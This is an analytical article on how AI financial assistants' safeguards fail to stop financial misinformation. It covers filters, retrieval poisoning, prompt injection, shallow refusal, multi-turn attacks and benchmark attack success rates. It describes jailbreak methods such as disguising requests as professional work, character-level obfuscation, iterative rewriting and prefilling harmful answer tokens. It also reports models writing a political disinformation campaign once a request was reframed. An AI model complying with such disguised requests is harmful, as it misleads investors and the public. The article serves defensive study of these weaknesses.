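# Bypassing the safeguards of AI financial assistants to produce misinformation: evidence and defences

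## Financial assistants, their safeguards and financial misinformation

A financial assistant is a system that uses a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies) to answer questions about money, markets or financial products. Banks and brokers offer such assistants to customers and staff, and people also ask general chatbots about money. The firm that runs an assistant, its operator, relies on safeguards, which are measures inside or around the model meant to stop harmful content. This includes financial misinformation, which is false or misleading content about money, markets or financial products. Misinformation can get past the safeguards in several ways, some of which involve no attacker.

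Most assistants at American brokers probably never talk to customers. *GenAI*, guidance for 2026 from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these brokers, reports that firms have begun with internal work and that their most common use is summarising long documents and extracting facts from them. *Banking Done Right* (2025), however, describes a retail bank's assistant, Ryt AI, which takes customers' requests in ordinary language and passes them to programs that act on them.

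### The path of a question

Suppose a fictional broker, Tarnbay, runs an assistant for its customers. One customer asks what the Quillmere Income Fund, also fictional, costs and whether it is a safe place for money she needs next year. The fund's factsheet lists a charge of 0.85% a year, a further 3% for anyone who sells within two years, and a loss of 9% in the worst year so far. Her question is harmless, but it passes through the same parts of the assistant as a hostile one would.

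A customer's message first goes through the input filter, a separate model or set of rules that decides whether the message may go on to the main model. Papers often call this filter a guardrail. In Ryt AI it runs before everything else and checks the latest message, earlier turns of the conversation and text that the system extracts from images. Some filters rewrite messages as well as block them. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) describes rephrasing a message to break up instructions hidden in its form. The input filter checks only the customer's side of the conversation. It has no factsheet to inspect, and the answer does not exist yet. It passes the Quillmere question, and it would probably also pass a polite request for a cheerful paragraph about the fund, whatever the sender meant to do with it.

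Tarnbay's software then puts the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, in front of the question. The customer normally doesn't see it. Tarnbay's might tell the model to take costs only from factsheets and to leave personal recommendations to human advisers. A system prompt is more text for the model to process. It doesn't inspect anything, and it works only as far as the model follows it. Its author wrote it before the conversation began, so it covers only the cases they thought of.

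The next safeguard lies in the model's own parameters, because its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests. The model receives more than the input filter does: the system prompt, the conversation and any documents that the system adds. However, it cannot independently check them. If Quillmere opened after the developer collected the training text, that text contains no facts about the fund, and the model may generate plausible ones. The model also cannot establish from the text who is typing, since a customer, a student and a swindler can all send the same words.

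The assistant gets its facts through retrieval, which means fetching documents or news for the model to use in its answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested question-answering systems at the data company Bloomberg that retrieved news and company filings. Many assistants also have tools, such as a price feed or a calculator, and some can place orders or move money. Retrieval software typically ranks documents by how well they match the question, not by whether they are true, so a forged notice about Quillmere may score as well as the genuine factsheet. The forged notice would also enter after the input filter has run. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university's policy assistant with a similar layout, in which the first check runs before retrieval and so covers the question but none of the documents.

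After the model writes a draft, an output filter checks it. Carolina Guide's filter corrects minor breaches and rejects drafts with major ones, and the system requires a minimum number of citations for any substantive answer. Other designs save effort by checking only some answers. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter, Jev, that scores each question for harmfulness, blocks high-scoring questions immediately, and checks the answer only when the question's score falls in a middle range. This filter would miss a false answer to an innocent financial question, because the question would score low and the answer would not be checked.

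An output filter has the words that the customer will read, but nothing to compare them with unless the operator also supplies the factsheet. There is some dispute about how well a filter can detect false claims from wording alone. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, call detecting false financial claims without outside evidence inherently challenging, yet they report accuracy of 95.4% and 96.3% on the two test sets of a competition on that task, using models they had trained for it. These scores suggest that the false claims in the competition's data differed from the true ones in tone or internal consistency. A draft that wrongly gives Quillmere's charge as 0.58% in a calm, well-formed sentence may have neither flaw.

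If all goes well, the customer reads that the fund costs 0.85% a year, that selling next year would cost her another 3%, that the fund has lost 9% in a single year, and that the fund may not suit money she needs so soon.

The last safeguard is human review, supported by logs. FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version was in use and when, and having people check the answers for errors. A reviewer can open the factsheet and notice that one account has sent forty similar requests, which no check on a single message would reveal. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that operators can also cut off a malicious user after a message is flagged, and can use reviewers' labels to improve the filter. The developers of Ryt AI claim to block a newly reported attack pattern within hours. But a reviewer who reads the log the next morning can't protect a customer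 who has already acted on the answer.

American brokers are already subject to a stricter kind of human review. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, which governs what brokers may tell investors, generally requires a qualified principal to approve a message before its first use if it will go to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. FINRA asked for comments on modernising the rule in *Regulatory Notice 26 14* (2026). According to Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Amendments To Rule 2210 Focusing On Modernizing Supervision And Review*, the plan would let each firm decide, based on risk, which messages need approval in advance.

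### What counts as financial misinformation

The definition does not depend on intent, because an invented fee misleads the reader equally whether it comes from a model or a fraudster. Content can mislead through a false statement, an omission, or an unsuitable recommendation that the assistant presents as fact. For the Quillmere customer, "the charge is 0.58% a year" is a false statement, since the charge is 0.85%. Giving the correct figure without mentioning the 3% charge for selling early would still mislead somebody who must sell next year. "Quillmere is the right place for your money" may rest on accurate figures but be unsuitable for her circumstances, and a filter without information about those circumstances cannot detect the problem.

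Research on detection has concentrated on outright falsehood. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) sorts 13 types of financial misinformation, from rumours to impersonation scams, by how they manipulate: false figures, false signals about price direction, heightened emotion, or invented causes. Most types combine several of these. A misleading advertisement, for example, may carry a fake rate of return, an exaggerated promise of profit and a story about where the profit comes from. The mechanisms do not include omission or unsuitability, so a detector that scores well on such material may still miss both.

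An answer based on an untrue premise is not misinformation as long as it stays labelled as a supposition. An analyst might, for example, ask what would happen to Quillmere if interest rates doubled. Bloomberg's taxonomy of risks also distinguishes false narratives from business hypotheticals.

Whether a financial statement is allowed also depends on who makes it. In the United States, a newspaper columnist may print "Quillmere should return 8% next year" as an opinion. A broker who sends the same sentence to ordinary customers generally breaks Rule 2210, which bars brokers from predicting or projecting performance. This is still a breach if the fund later returns exactly 8%. The rule also requires brokers to consider who will read a message and not to omit material information.

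The difference comes from the relationship with the reader. A broker's customers may act on what it tells them, and it may earn money when they do. A columnist writes for the general public and doesn't know any reader's finances. American law on investment advisers exempts genuine newspapers and financial publications of general and regular circulation, and the U.S. Supreme Court applied that exemption to an investment newsletter in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). *Was This Whiz Kid an Investment Adviser* (2016) quotes the Court's condition that the publisher's communications with subscribers stay "entirely impersonal". The federal ban on securities fraud still covers columnists. A chatbot fits this scheme awkwardly because it answers one person about her own savings.

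The rules on projections are also changing. On 15 October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, approved an exception that will let brokers project performance under certain conditions. According to Mayer Brown's *Amendments To FINRA Rule 2210 Permit Use Of Projected Performance* (2026), the firm must have written policies that keep the projection relevant to its audience's finances and aims, disclose the assumptions and risks, and keep a record of the projection's source. National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns* reports that FINRA expects mainly institutions and other sophisticated investors to receive such projections, and that it has yet to set a starting date. The 8% sentence may therefore become lawful for a pension fund's managers but remain a breach for the customer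 with one year to go, and a filter cannot distinguish the two cases from the sentence alone.

### Three routes to a misleading answer

A user may want a financial assistant to produce misinformation. For example, a user who holds Quillmere units and hopes to attract other buyers might ask for a post that promises guaranteed returns. If the model would normally refuse, the user may try a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. The user knows the promise is false. The victims are strangers who read the post, and perhaps the assistant's operator, if its name appears in a screenshot. The useful defences are those that withhold the text: refusal training, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and suspension of accounts that keep trying. A warning at the end of the answer does very little, because the user will delete it.

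In another kind of attack, the user is honest but a third party has corrupted what the assistant reads. The attacker might plant a false report that Quillmere has dropped its exit charge, which the assistant then retrieves. In prompt injection, the planted text instead contains instructions, which the model follows as if they came from its user or operator. A defence that looks only for hidden instructions will miss false reports. Gehrmann and colleagues describe the model as a mediator of the risk when its input is false, and as the source in other cases. The victim is the customer, whose question contains nothing for an input filter to catch. Protection therefore depends on which sources the operator admits, whether the assistant compares several of them, and how firmly the system separates retrieved text from instructions.

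Gehrmann and colleagues put prompt injection and jailbreaking into one category, which they define as user behaviour. This may be practical for people who label messages, since both leave traces in the text. But it obscures who needs protecting, because a jailbreak comes from the user, while a prompt injection can reach the model through a document when the user has done nothing wrong.

An assistant can also make mistakes. FINRA uses the word hallucination for inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. A model can also repeat a falsehood from its training text, take last year's charge from an old factsheet, or leave out the 3% because the customer asked for a short answer. The customer is again the victim, but there is no attacker. Refusal training doesn't help here, since Tarnbay wants the assistant to answer her. Accurate, current sources help, as do tests on ordinary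 questions and citations that she can follow.

*Multimodal Financial Foundation Models (MFFMs)* (2025) similarly distinguishes misinformation that people spread or generate from hallucination, and lists retrieval as one possible remedy for hallucination. However, each outside source that an operator connects to reduce hallucination is also a place where an intruder can plant malicious content.

### Attack success rate

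Developers look for weaknesses by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The usual result is an attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts that a judge counts as producing harmful output. The judge may be a person, a simple program that searches for refusal phrases, or a judge model, which is a language model used to classify another model's answers as harmful or not.

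Suppose testers write 50 requests for false claims about invented funds and send each one four times, for a total of 200 attempts. The input filter stops 120, the model refuses 50, and the output filter blocks 10, which leaves 20 answers. The judge rates 14 of them as harmful and the other 6 as too vague to mislead anyone.

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{14}{200} = 7\%$$

A different team might count a request as successful if any of its four tries worked. If the 14 harmful answers came from 10 different requests, that team would report 10 out of 50, or 20%, from the same run. Published rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of tries per request and the same counting rule.

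The choice of requests can matter just as much. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* tested an input filter, Jev, on general prompts, none specific to finance. At one fixed setting, Jev let through 2 of 520 harmful requests (0.4%) in a collection called AdvBench and 15 of 200 unsafe requests (7.5%) in another, XSTest. It also blocked 24 of XSTest's safe prompts, which resemble unsafe ones on the surface, and the model refused three more. These are false refusals, legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks. An assistant that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be of no use to the Quillmere customer, so attack success and false refusals should be reported together.

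Judges also make mistakes. The experimenters checked the three safe prompts that the model had apparently refused before they added any filter. The model had answered one of them, a question about pineapples joining political parties, but the phrase-matching program had recorded the answer as a refusal. With financial text, a judge is more likely to miss misinformation. A judge model without the factsheet may accept an incorrect charge of 0.58% a year as harmless, which makes the measured attack success rate too low.

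## Why safeguards miss harmful financial requests

Harm in finance depends on intent, audience and truth, and the text may show none of them. The safeguards inside a financial assistant therefore have the same difficulty as a judge model without the factsheet. They also fail for four other reasons. First, models learn to refuse mainly from examples of overt harm, and this training mostly affects the opening words of a reply. Second, many checks assess one message at a time. Third, the model receives instructions and documents as a single text. Fourth, operators change the model's behaviour after its developer has finished with it. One failure can have several of these causes, but they call for different defences.

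### One paragraph, three verdicts

A filter that receives only a passage of text can't distinguish a misleading use of it from a legitimate one. For example, a paragraph about the fictional Quillmere fund reads: "The Quillmere Income Fund pays a guaranteed return of 8% a year. Your capital is never at risk." Tarnbay's compliance team puts it in a course for new staff as an example of what they must never send to a customer, a newspaper quotes it in a story about savers who lost money, and a salesman runs it as an advertisement. The course and the story are legitimate, but the advertisement is misleading because the fund lost 9% in its worst year. The filter can block the advertisement only by blocking the course and the story too.

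Linguists distinguish using words to assert something from mentioning them to discuss them, and context such as quotation marks or a course heading can sometimes show a reader which is happening. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) reports that even GPT-4 was very sensitive to particular words when it had to draw this distinction in online speech. Datasets of harmful content also contain mislabelled quotations. A filter that confuses the two would also block investor education. For example, FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud* warns that claims of high guaranteed returns with little or no risk are classic signs of fraud, and it has to mention guaranteed returns to give that warning.

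An advertisement may legitimately use the word "guaranteed". *COBS 4.2 Fair, clear and not misleading communications*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, tells firms not to call a feature "guaranteed" unless the word can fairly describe it and they explain, clearly and prominently, what makes it fair. A deposit with a contractually fixed rate might meet those conditions. A message to a professional client also may not need all the information that an ordinary customer should get.

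Intent is even harder to judge, because a dishonest user can claim an honest purpose. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, point out that harmful requests in banking, investment and insurance can look legally or professionally plausible, and that most red-teaming benchmarks are too general to capture this. Gehrmann and colleagues likewise say that attackers commonly disguise harmful requests as ordinary business. They leave the exact definitions in their taxonomy to each firm, which must fit them to its use case and jurisdiction, so a ready-made filter is unlikely to contain the right ones.

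*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* tested 14 models on 1,826 pairs of financial news paragraphs, each made up of an original and a version with a small change, such as revenue growth of 28% instead of 8%. When models had to judge a single paragraph from the text alone, the best score without worked examples was 53.6%, from DeepSeek-reasoner, which is close to guessing. Worked examples raised the best score only to 56.7%. When models received both versions and had to name the kind of manipulation, accuracy was between 85% and 97%. The tasks differ, since in the second one the model knows that something has changed, but the gap suggests that models can recognise an alteration and fail on single paragraphs mostly because they have nothing to compare them with.

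Hoang and Nguyen got their much higher scores from models they had trained for the task. A detector trained this way can learn the habits of whoever wrote the falsehoods, and GPT-4.1 wrote all of those in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*. The training can't supply recent facts, such as the charge on a fund that opened last month.

Input filters will miss harmful intent, and output filters will miss false statements, unless the operator supplies the factsheet and specifies the intended readers and where the text will be published. If the purpose is still unclear, a person has to ask about it.

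### Refusal in the opening words

A developer teaches a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and by rewarding the answers that people prefer. What the model learns depends on the requests the developer picks. Developers don't always publish these requests, but the categories used by public filter models give a hint. The original version of Llama Guard, one of the filters that Gehrmann and colleagues tested, concentrates on topics such as violence, sexual content and criminal planning, none of which resembles a polite request for an upbeat note about Quillmere.

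*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training only makes a model's existing refusal patterns more likely, and so will probably not extend to attacks unlike those in the training data. The argument rests mostly on an analogy with findings about reasoning training, not on measurements of safety training. But it would explain why a model that refuses to help with a burglary may readily help write a misleading financial brochure.

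There is better evidence about where in a reply the training acts. A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it chooses each one in light of everything before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, write the probability of a harmful reply *h* to a request *x* as a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

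The probability that a model writes a harmful reply is the probability that it begins with the reply's first token multiplied by the probability that it then writes the rest. Training can bring this product to zero by bringing only the first probability to zero, even if the second stays at 1. In this case, called shallow refusal, the model never begins the harmful reply but would finish it if anything got it started.

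Qi and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock apologies. The versions without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the instructions. When the researchers made these versions begin each reply with a short apology, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, nearly the same reduction as safety training produces.

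The reverse also held. When the experimenters supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%. The probabilities that the trained and untrained models gave to each token of a harmful answer differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

Qi and colleagues point to the training examples to explain why safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse partway through. When developers later reward the model for its own answers, a model that always opens with an apology rarely begins a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for how one continues.

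Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an account based on the mathematics of training. Once a refusal is under way, even an untrained model can predict how it continues, so the later tokens leave little error for training to correct. If the model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, they show that the gradient of its next-token probabilities, which governs how much training can change them, has a size below

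$$C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$$

where *C* limits how quickly the model's raw scores can change with its parameters. At ε = 0.01 the bound is about a seventh of *C*. However, when they measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, the probabilities rose after the first few tokens and levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5 the bound is just *C*, so the theorem by itself doesn't show that learning fades in these models. Lyu and colleagues themselves treat the measurements as support for a softer version of their assumption.

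*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason for the same pattern. Early tokens affect every later prediction, so training adjusts them through many error terms at once, but it adjusts late tokens through little more than their own error terms.

Recent papers overstate how clear it is that shallow refusal still describes the models in commercial use. *SafeThinker* (2026) and *ShallowDefend* (2026) both treat it as established, but they rely on the 2024 experiments. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, more cautiously finds the evidence compatible with shallow refusal in selected models and settings, and notes that it does not establish that training after the initial stage changes only a model's style. In finance, Dimino and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded more often when models chose their words more randomly. This would be expected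 if refusal is shallow, because a model that chooses its first word more randomly will more often fail to begin with an apology.

In 2025, Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu at the University of Technology Sydney asked a commercial model to write disinformation about Australian political parties, and it refused. When they presented the same task as harmless professional work, the model produced a social media campaign that falsely described the Labor Party's policy on superannuation (Australian retirement savings) as a kind of inheritance tax. Several other popular models behaved similarly. Tian and Rizoiu did not name the models or report how often this happened, and their work had not been peer reviewed.

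The Sydney researchers take their result as confirmation of shallow refusal, but it fits the first cause equally well. Qi and colleagues changed the opening of the reply, whereas the Sydney test changed the request, and a model might answer a reworded request because its stated purpose seems acceptable. The test does show that a model's refusal of a direct request is poor evidence that it will refuse a disguised one.

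Refusal training acts most strongly early in a reply, so a financial assistant can produce misinformation even without an attacker. For example, a misleading sentence about Quillmere can appear in the fourth paragraph of an otherwise helpful answer. Because the model's own training fails here, the defence is to extend that training to financial harms and the full length of a reply, and to use an output filter that checks the entire reply.

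### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Suppose the Quillmere customer asks about the fund's best years, then asks for a shorter answer, and then for a version she can forward to her brother. Her messages are all ordinary and the answers may all be accurate, but the text her brother receives includes the good years and omits the 3% exit charge and the 9% loss. An input filter that checks only the latest message would flag none of her requests.

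Dishonest users can also spread a request over several turns. Some of the inputs that Gehrmann and colleagues labelled safe in their red-teaming data were parts of longer attacks, although the labels were correct for each message on its own. Dimino and colleagues ran automated attacks over many rounds, adapting each attempt to the last answer, and scored both whether the attack succeeded and how severe the output was. Longer interaction raised the success rate and drew out more serious and more usable financial content, two effects that a single-message test would miss.

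The model may contribute to the drift. Lyu and colleagues describe a tendency in models to continue a text in the direction it has already taken, and in a conversation that text includes the model's earlier answers. They tested this only within single replies, so its strength across turns is unknown.

To catch harmful requests, operators need to judge the whole conversation, as Ryt AI's input filter begins to do, and check a finished text against its sources whenever the user is about to send it to someone else. They also need records that link conversations, because a patient user can start a new one.

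### One stream of text

Before the model answers, Tarnbay's software joins the system prompt, the customer's question and the retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each part begins. But the markers are tokens too, and they influence the model only through what it learned in training, so a sentence in a factsheet can still have the effect of an instruction.

A marker's learned effect can be strong. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal states partway through harmful answers. The states reflected the harm much more clearly at an inserted marker, of the kind that opens the assistant's turn, than at the words of the answer. This is evidence that markers can help in recognising harm, but it doesn't show that they keep documents apart from instructions. If a few tokens can have this much effect, they could also be misused, so an operator has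 to control who can insert them.

The altered paragraphs in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* contained no instructions, but they were the kind of news an assistant might retrieve. An assistant that only has to summarise such a paragraph has even less reason to question it than a model that has to judge it. If its summary matches the paragraph, an output filter that compares the two will approve it.

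The input filter has usually run before the model retrieves documents, so defences have to cover the documents themselves and what the model is allowed to do. An operator can vet and compare sources, and can prevent retrieved text from triggering an order or a payment.

### What operators change

A developer tests the model it releases, but the customer uses that model with Tarnbay's system prompt and perhaps after fine-tuning (further training on the firm's own examples). Either can unintentionally weaken a safeguard.

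The risk from system prompts is easy to see but harder to measure. An instruction to keep answers brief and positive could lead the model to leave out Quillmere's exit charge. An operator can also keep a default that doesn't suit its business. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of AILuminate, a general safety benchmark that accepts financial advice if it comes with a disclaimer. A disclaimer alone may not satisfy a broker's legal duties.

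Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models on three harmless tasks and then counted harmful answers to harmful requests. They repeated the training with a constraint that keeps the first few tokens of each reply close to what the original model would have written.

| Training task | Model | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
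| Summarising dialogues | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| Writing database queries | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| School mathematics | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The first row is worrying because summarising is also American brokers' most common use of these systems. But Gemma hardly changed on any task, so the damage depends heavily on the model. None of the training data was financial, and both models are now old.

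Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by changing how its responses begin. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on harmful examples, the largest changes were in the first few tokens of its responses, where its refusals had been. They suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data has a similar effect. Adding a constraint on these early changes made little difference to performance on summarising and database queries, but Llama's accuracy in mathematics was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

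In these cases, the developer's refusal training fails, and the developer's own test results won't show this failure. Operators therefore have to retest the assistant with their own system prompt after every change to the prompt or the parameters.

### Repair through training and reasoning

Some of these causes may be temporary. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, often followed by the beginning of a harmful answer, so that it learned to break off and refuse. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model then produced harmful completions 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. It remained about as useful as before, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model, down from 51.8%. Lyu and colleagues think this kind of training should go further and teach models to recover at any point in a reply.

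Other proposals have the system assess a request before it answers. *SafeThinker* sorts requests into high, low and uncertain risk, and applies extra control to the uncertain ones. *ShallowDefend* keeps the safeguard near the start of the reply but replaces the apology with an explicit assessment and decision. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that models' internal states separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as an answer went on, so at least some models carry a usable signal of harm even when they keep writing. This is hard to reconcile with Tian and Rizoiu's claim that a model isn't truly aware of what is harmful.

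Results so far are disappointing for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so seem well suited to such an assessment. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A simple classifier, given a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, could already predict whether the model would refuse, scoring between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

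Ri and colleagues then compared each model's answers with and without reasoning. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same outcome. Where reasoning changed the outcome, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three models tended to comply more with both, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision isn't necessarily bad, because some requests are clear from the start. The models are also small compared with the leading commercial ones, and the prompts were not specific to finance. But the result is evidence against the assumption that visible deliberation means the model is weighing up the request.

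Better training looks most promising against shallow refusal and the damage from fine-tuning. It could also help with long conversations if the training examples are themselves conversations. It will help less with problems that depend on the user's intent, the audience or the truth of a claim. A model that reasons carefully might notice that "guaranteed" conflicts with a 9% loss, but only if it has the factsheet, and reasoning can't establish whether the user is a trainer or a salesman. If the factsheet is forged, the model can reason carefully from it and still argue for a wrong answer.

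### Causes and frequencies

Gehrmann and colleagues define risk as a combination of an event's probability and its severity. Explaining how an assistant can mislead people isn't enough to estimate how often it will. A taxonomy lists hazards, but their probability has to be measured by applying benchmarks or red teaming to the whole system.

Figures from experiments on a mechanism can't replace that measurement. The 42.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat applies when someone else has already written the first five tokens of the reply. Tarnbay's customers type into a message box and normally couldn't do that. How often they get a misleading answer depends on what they ask, which model version Tarnbay runs, and what its other safeguards catch.

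## Benchmarks of refusal under adversarial prompting

Testers estimate how often safeguards fail by sending several models a fixed set of harmful requests, called a benchmark, and counting the harmful answers. Two benchmarks for finance appeared in 2026, and in both, some models gave harmful answers to more than 90% of the requests under adversarial prompting. These rates mostly measure how often a model gives practical help with financial wrongdoing, which only partly overlaps with financial misinformation.

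### Plain requests and attacked requests

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built *FINSAFETYBENCH* from 1,881 requests, each in English and Chinese. They based 1,201 on court judgments and on practice questions for the exams of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, and took the other 680 from three public collections. The requests fall into 14 categories. Eleven are crimes under Chinese law, such as market manipulation, money laundering and false invoicing. The other three are breaches of professional ethics: harming customers' interests, harming an employer's interests, and lack of independence and objectivity.

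Qwen3-32B summarised the court cases, DeepSeek-V3 turned the summaries into requests, and Qwen3-32B translated them. Three finance students who had passed Level II of the CFA exams then reviewed every request, and only those that all three accepted stayed in the collection.

The experimenters sent the requests to six open models (whose parameters anyone can download) with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Five are general models, and the sixth, XuanYuan-13B, is a Chinese model trained for finance. Each model received the requests first as written and then as altered by three automated attacks. One attack uses a second model to rewrite the request repeatedly based on the target's replies, one rewords the request and embeds it in a harmless-looking task, and one disguises the text at the character level. Qwen3-32B graded every answer from 1 (a full refusal) to 10 (a complete and fully harmful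 answer). Only a 10 counted as a success for the attacker.

For the eleven crimes, the success rates were as follows, with the rates under attack averaged over the three methods:

| Model | English, plain | English, attacked | Chinese, plain | Chinese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 32.3% | 0.8% | 52.7% |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.3% | 72.2% | 0.1% | 65.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.4% | 72.3% | 2.2% | 87.0% |
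| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.0% | 93.6% | 2.9% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.1% | 88.2% | 0.1% | 80.7% |
| XuanYuan-13B | 34.8% | 57.5% | 18.8% | 69.6% |

The five general models almost never failed on plain requests but often failed under attack. They showed a similar contrast on ethics requests, failing on at most 4.3% of plain requests and on 41% to 79% of requests under attack. Tian and Rizoiu saw a similar contrast in 2025 but reported no rates.

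Repeated rewriting could try up to 15 versions of a request, while the character-level disguise had one attempt, so the higher success rates for rewriting partly reflect the extra attempts. The character-level disguise still succeeded on 93% of English-language crime requests to Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-32B.

Hou and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their suggestion that financial training made XuanYuan more robust than the general models. Without any attack, XuanYuan gave fully harmful answers to about a third of the English crime requests, far more than any other model. Its average under attack is low mainly because the character-level disguise worked on only 6.5% of English crime requests, a lower rate than with no attack. The researchers think the model focused on the disguise and missed the underlying request. If so, the low rate comes from limited ability, and a more capable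 model with the same training might understand the request and answer it. Repeated rewriting worked on XuanYuan 89.8% of the time, about as often as on InternLM3 and GLM-4.

Their evidence on model size is also limited, because they compared only one pair of models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The larger model did slightly worse in five of six comparisons and ten points better in the sixth. This is a reason not to assume that larger models are safer, but it doesn't establish that size makes no difference. Extra safety instructions in the prompt lowered some of the attack rates and barely changed others.

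### How the selection of requests affects the results

Hou and colleagues included a request in the benchmark only if Qwen2.5-32B consistently refused it. They later tested the same model, so its near-zero failure rate on plain requests results from this selection and is not new evidence about the model.

The selection also affects the results for the other five models. The requests that Qwen2.5-32B answered straight away probably looked like ordinary business, and no model in the test received them. Suppose a salesman openly asks for an upbeat note on the Quillmere fund that leaves out its 3% exit charge. If Qwen2.5-32B writes the note, the benchmark excludes the request. The near-zero rates in the table therefore apply only to requests that at least one model had already identified as harmful. On an unfiltered collection, the general models would probably fail more often without any attack,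 and the contrast would be smaller.

The high rates under attack are harder to dismiss. If the selection of requests favoured any model, it favoured Qwen2.5-32B, which was tested only on requests it had already refused. Yet Qwen2.5-32B still had the second-highest English rate for crimes.

The project used Qwen3-32B to summarise the cases, translate the requests, rewrite them for two of the attacks and judge the answers. If the model fails to recognise some kind of misconduct, the error could enter at every stage. People checked the summaries, the translations and a sample of the verdicts, which limits the risk.

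The paper's claim that models are more vulnerable in Chinese than in English also needs qualifying. Averaged over the six models, the rate for crimes was 69% in English and 74% in Chinese, and for ethics it was 57% and 56%. On crimes, InternLM3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 did worse in English. The higher Chinese average comes from large gaps in the other three models, especially Llama-3, whose rate was 20 points higher in Chinese. A bank that serves customers in both languages should test both, but it can't predict from this benchmark which will be weaker.

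One of the English figures may also be wrong. Llama-3's 29.2% rate for crimes under the character-level attack averages eleven categories, including fraud at 84% and cybercrime at 80%, while none of the other nine exceeds 32%. In a separate breakdown of scores for the same attack, Llama-3 scores 10 on only 19.5% of all English requests, crimes and ethics together. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the two high entries are errors, Llama-3's true gap between the languages is wider than published.

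### GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2

Companies that deploy assistants often use larger models than these six. Hou and colleagues therefore ran the repeated-rewriting attack on GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with 25 requests from each category. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 35.27% of the crime requests and 66.67% of the ethics requests. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates were 89.45% and 70.67%.

The samples are small, with 275 crime requests and 75 ethics requests. On a larger sample of the same kind, GPT-5.1's rate would probably be between 30% and 41% for crimes and between 55% and 76% for ethics, so the difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. Categories of 25 requests are too small to rank reliably against each other.

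GPT-5.1 did much worse on ethics than on crimes, whereas the open models usually did worse on crimes. Hou and colleagues attribute the usual pattern to court cases and regulators' reports, which describe the steps of financial crimes in such detail that models have learned them well. This cannot fully explain the results, because GPT-5.1 was presumably trained on similar material. Llama-3 also did worse on ethics when the same attack was in English, at 45% against 35% for crimes. These two models resisted best. Plausibly, their training taught them to recognise crimes, but they missed breaches of professional duty because these look like office work.

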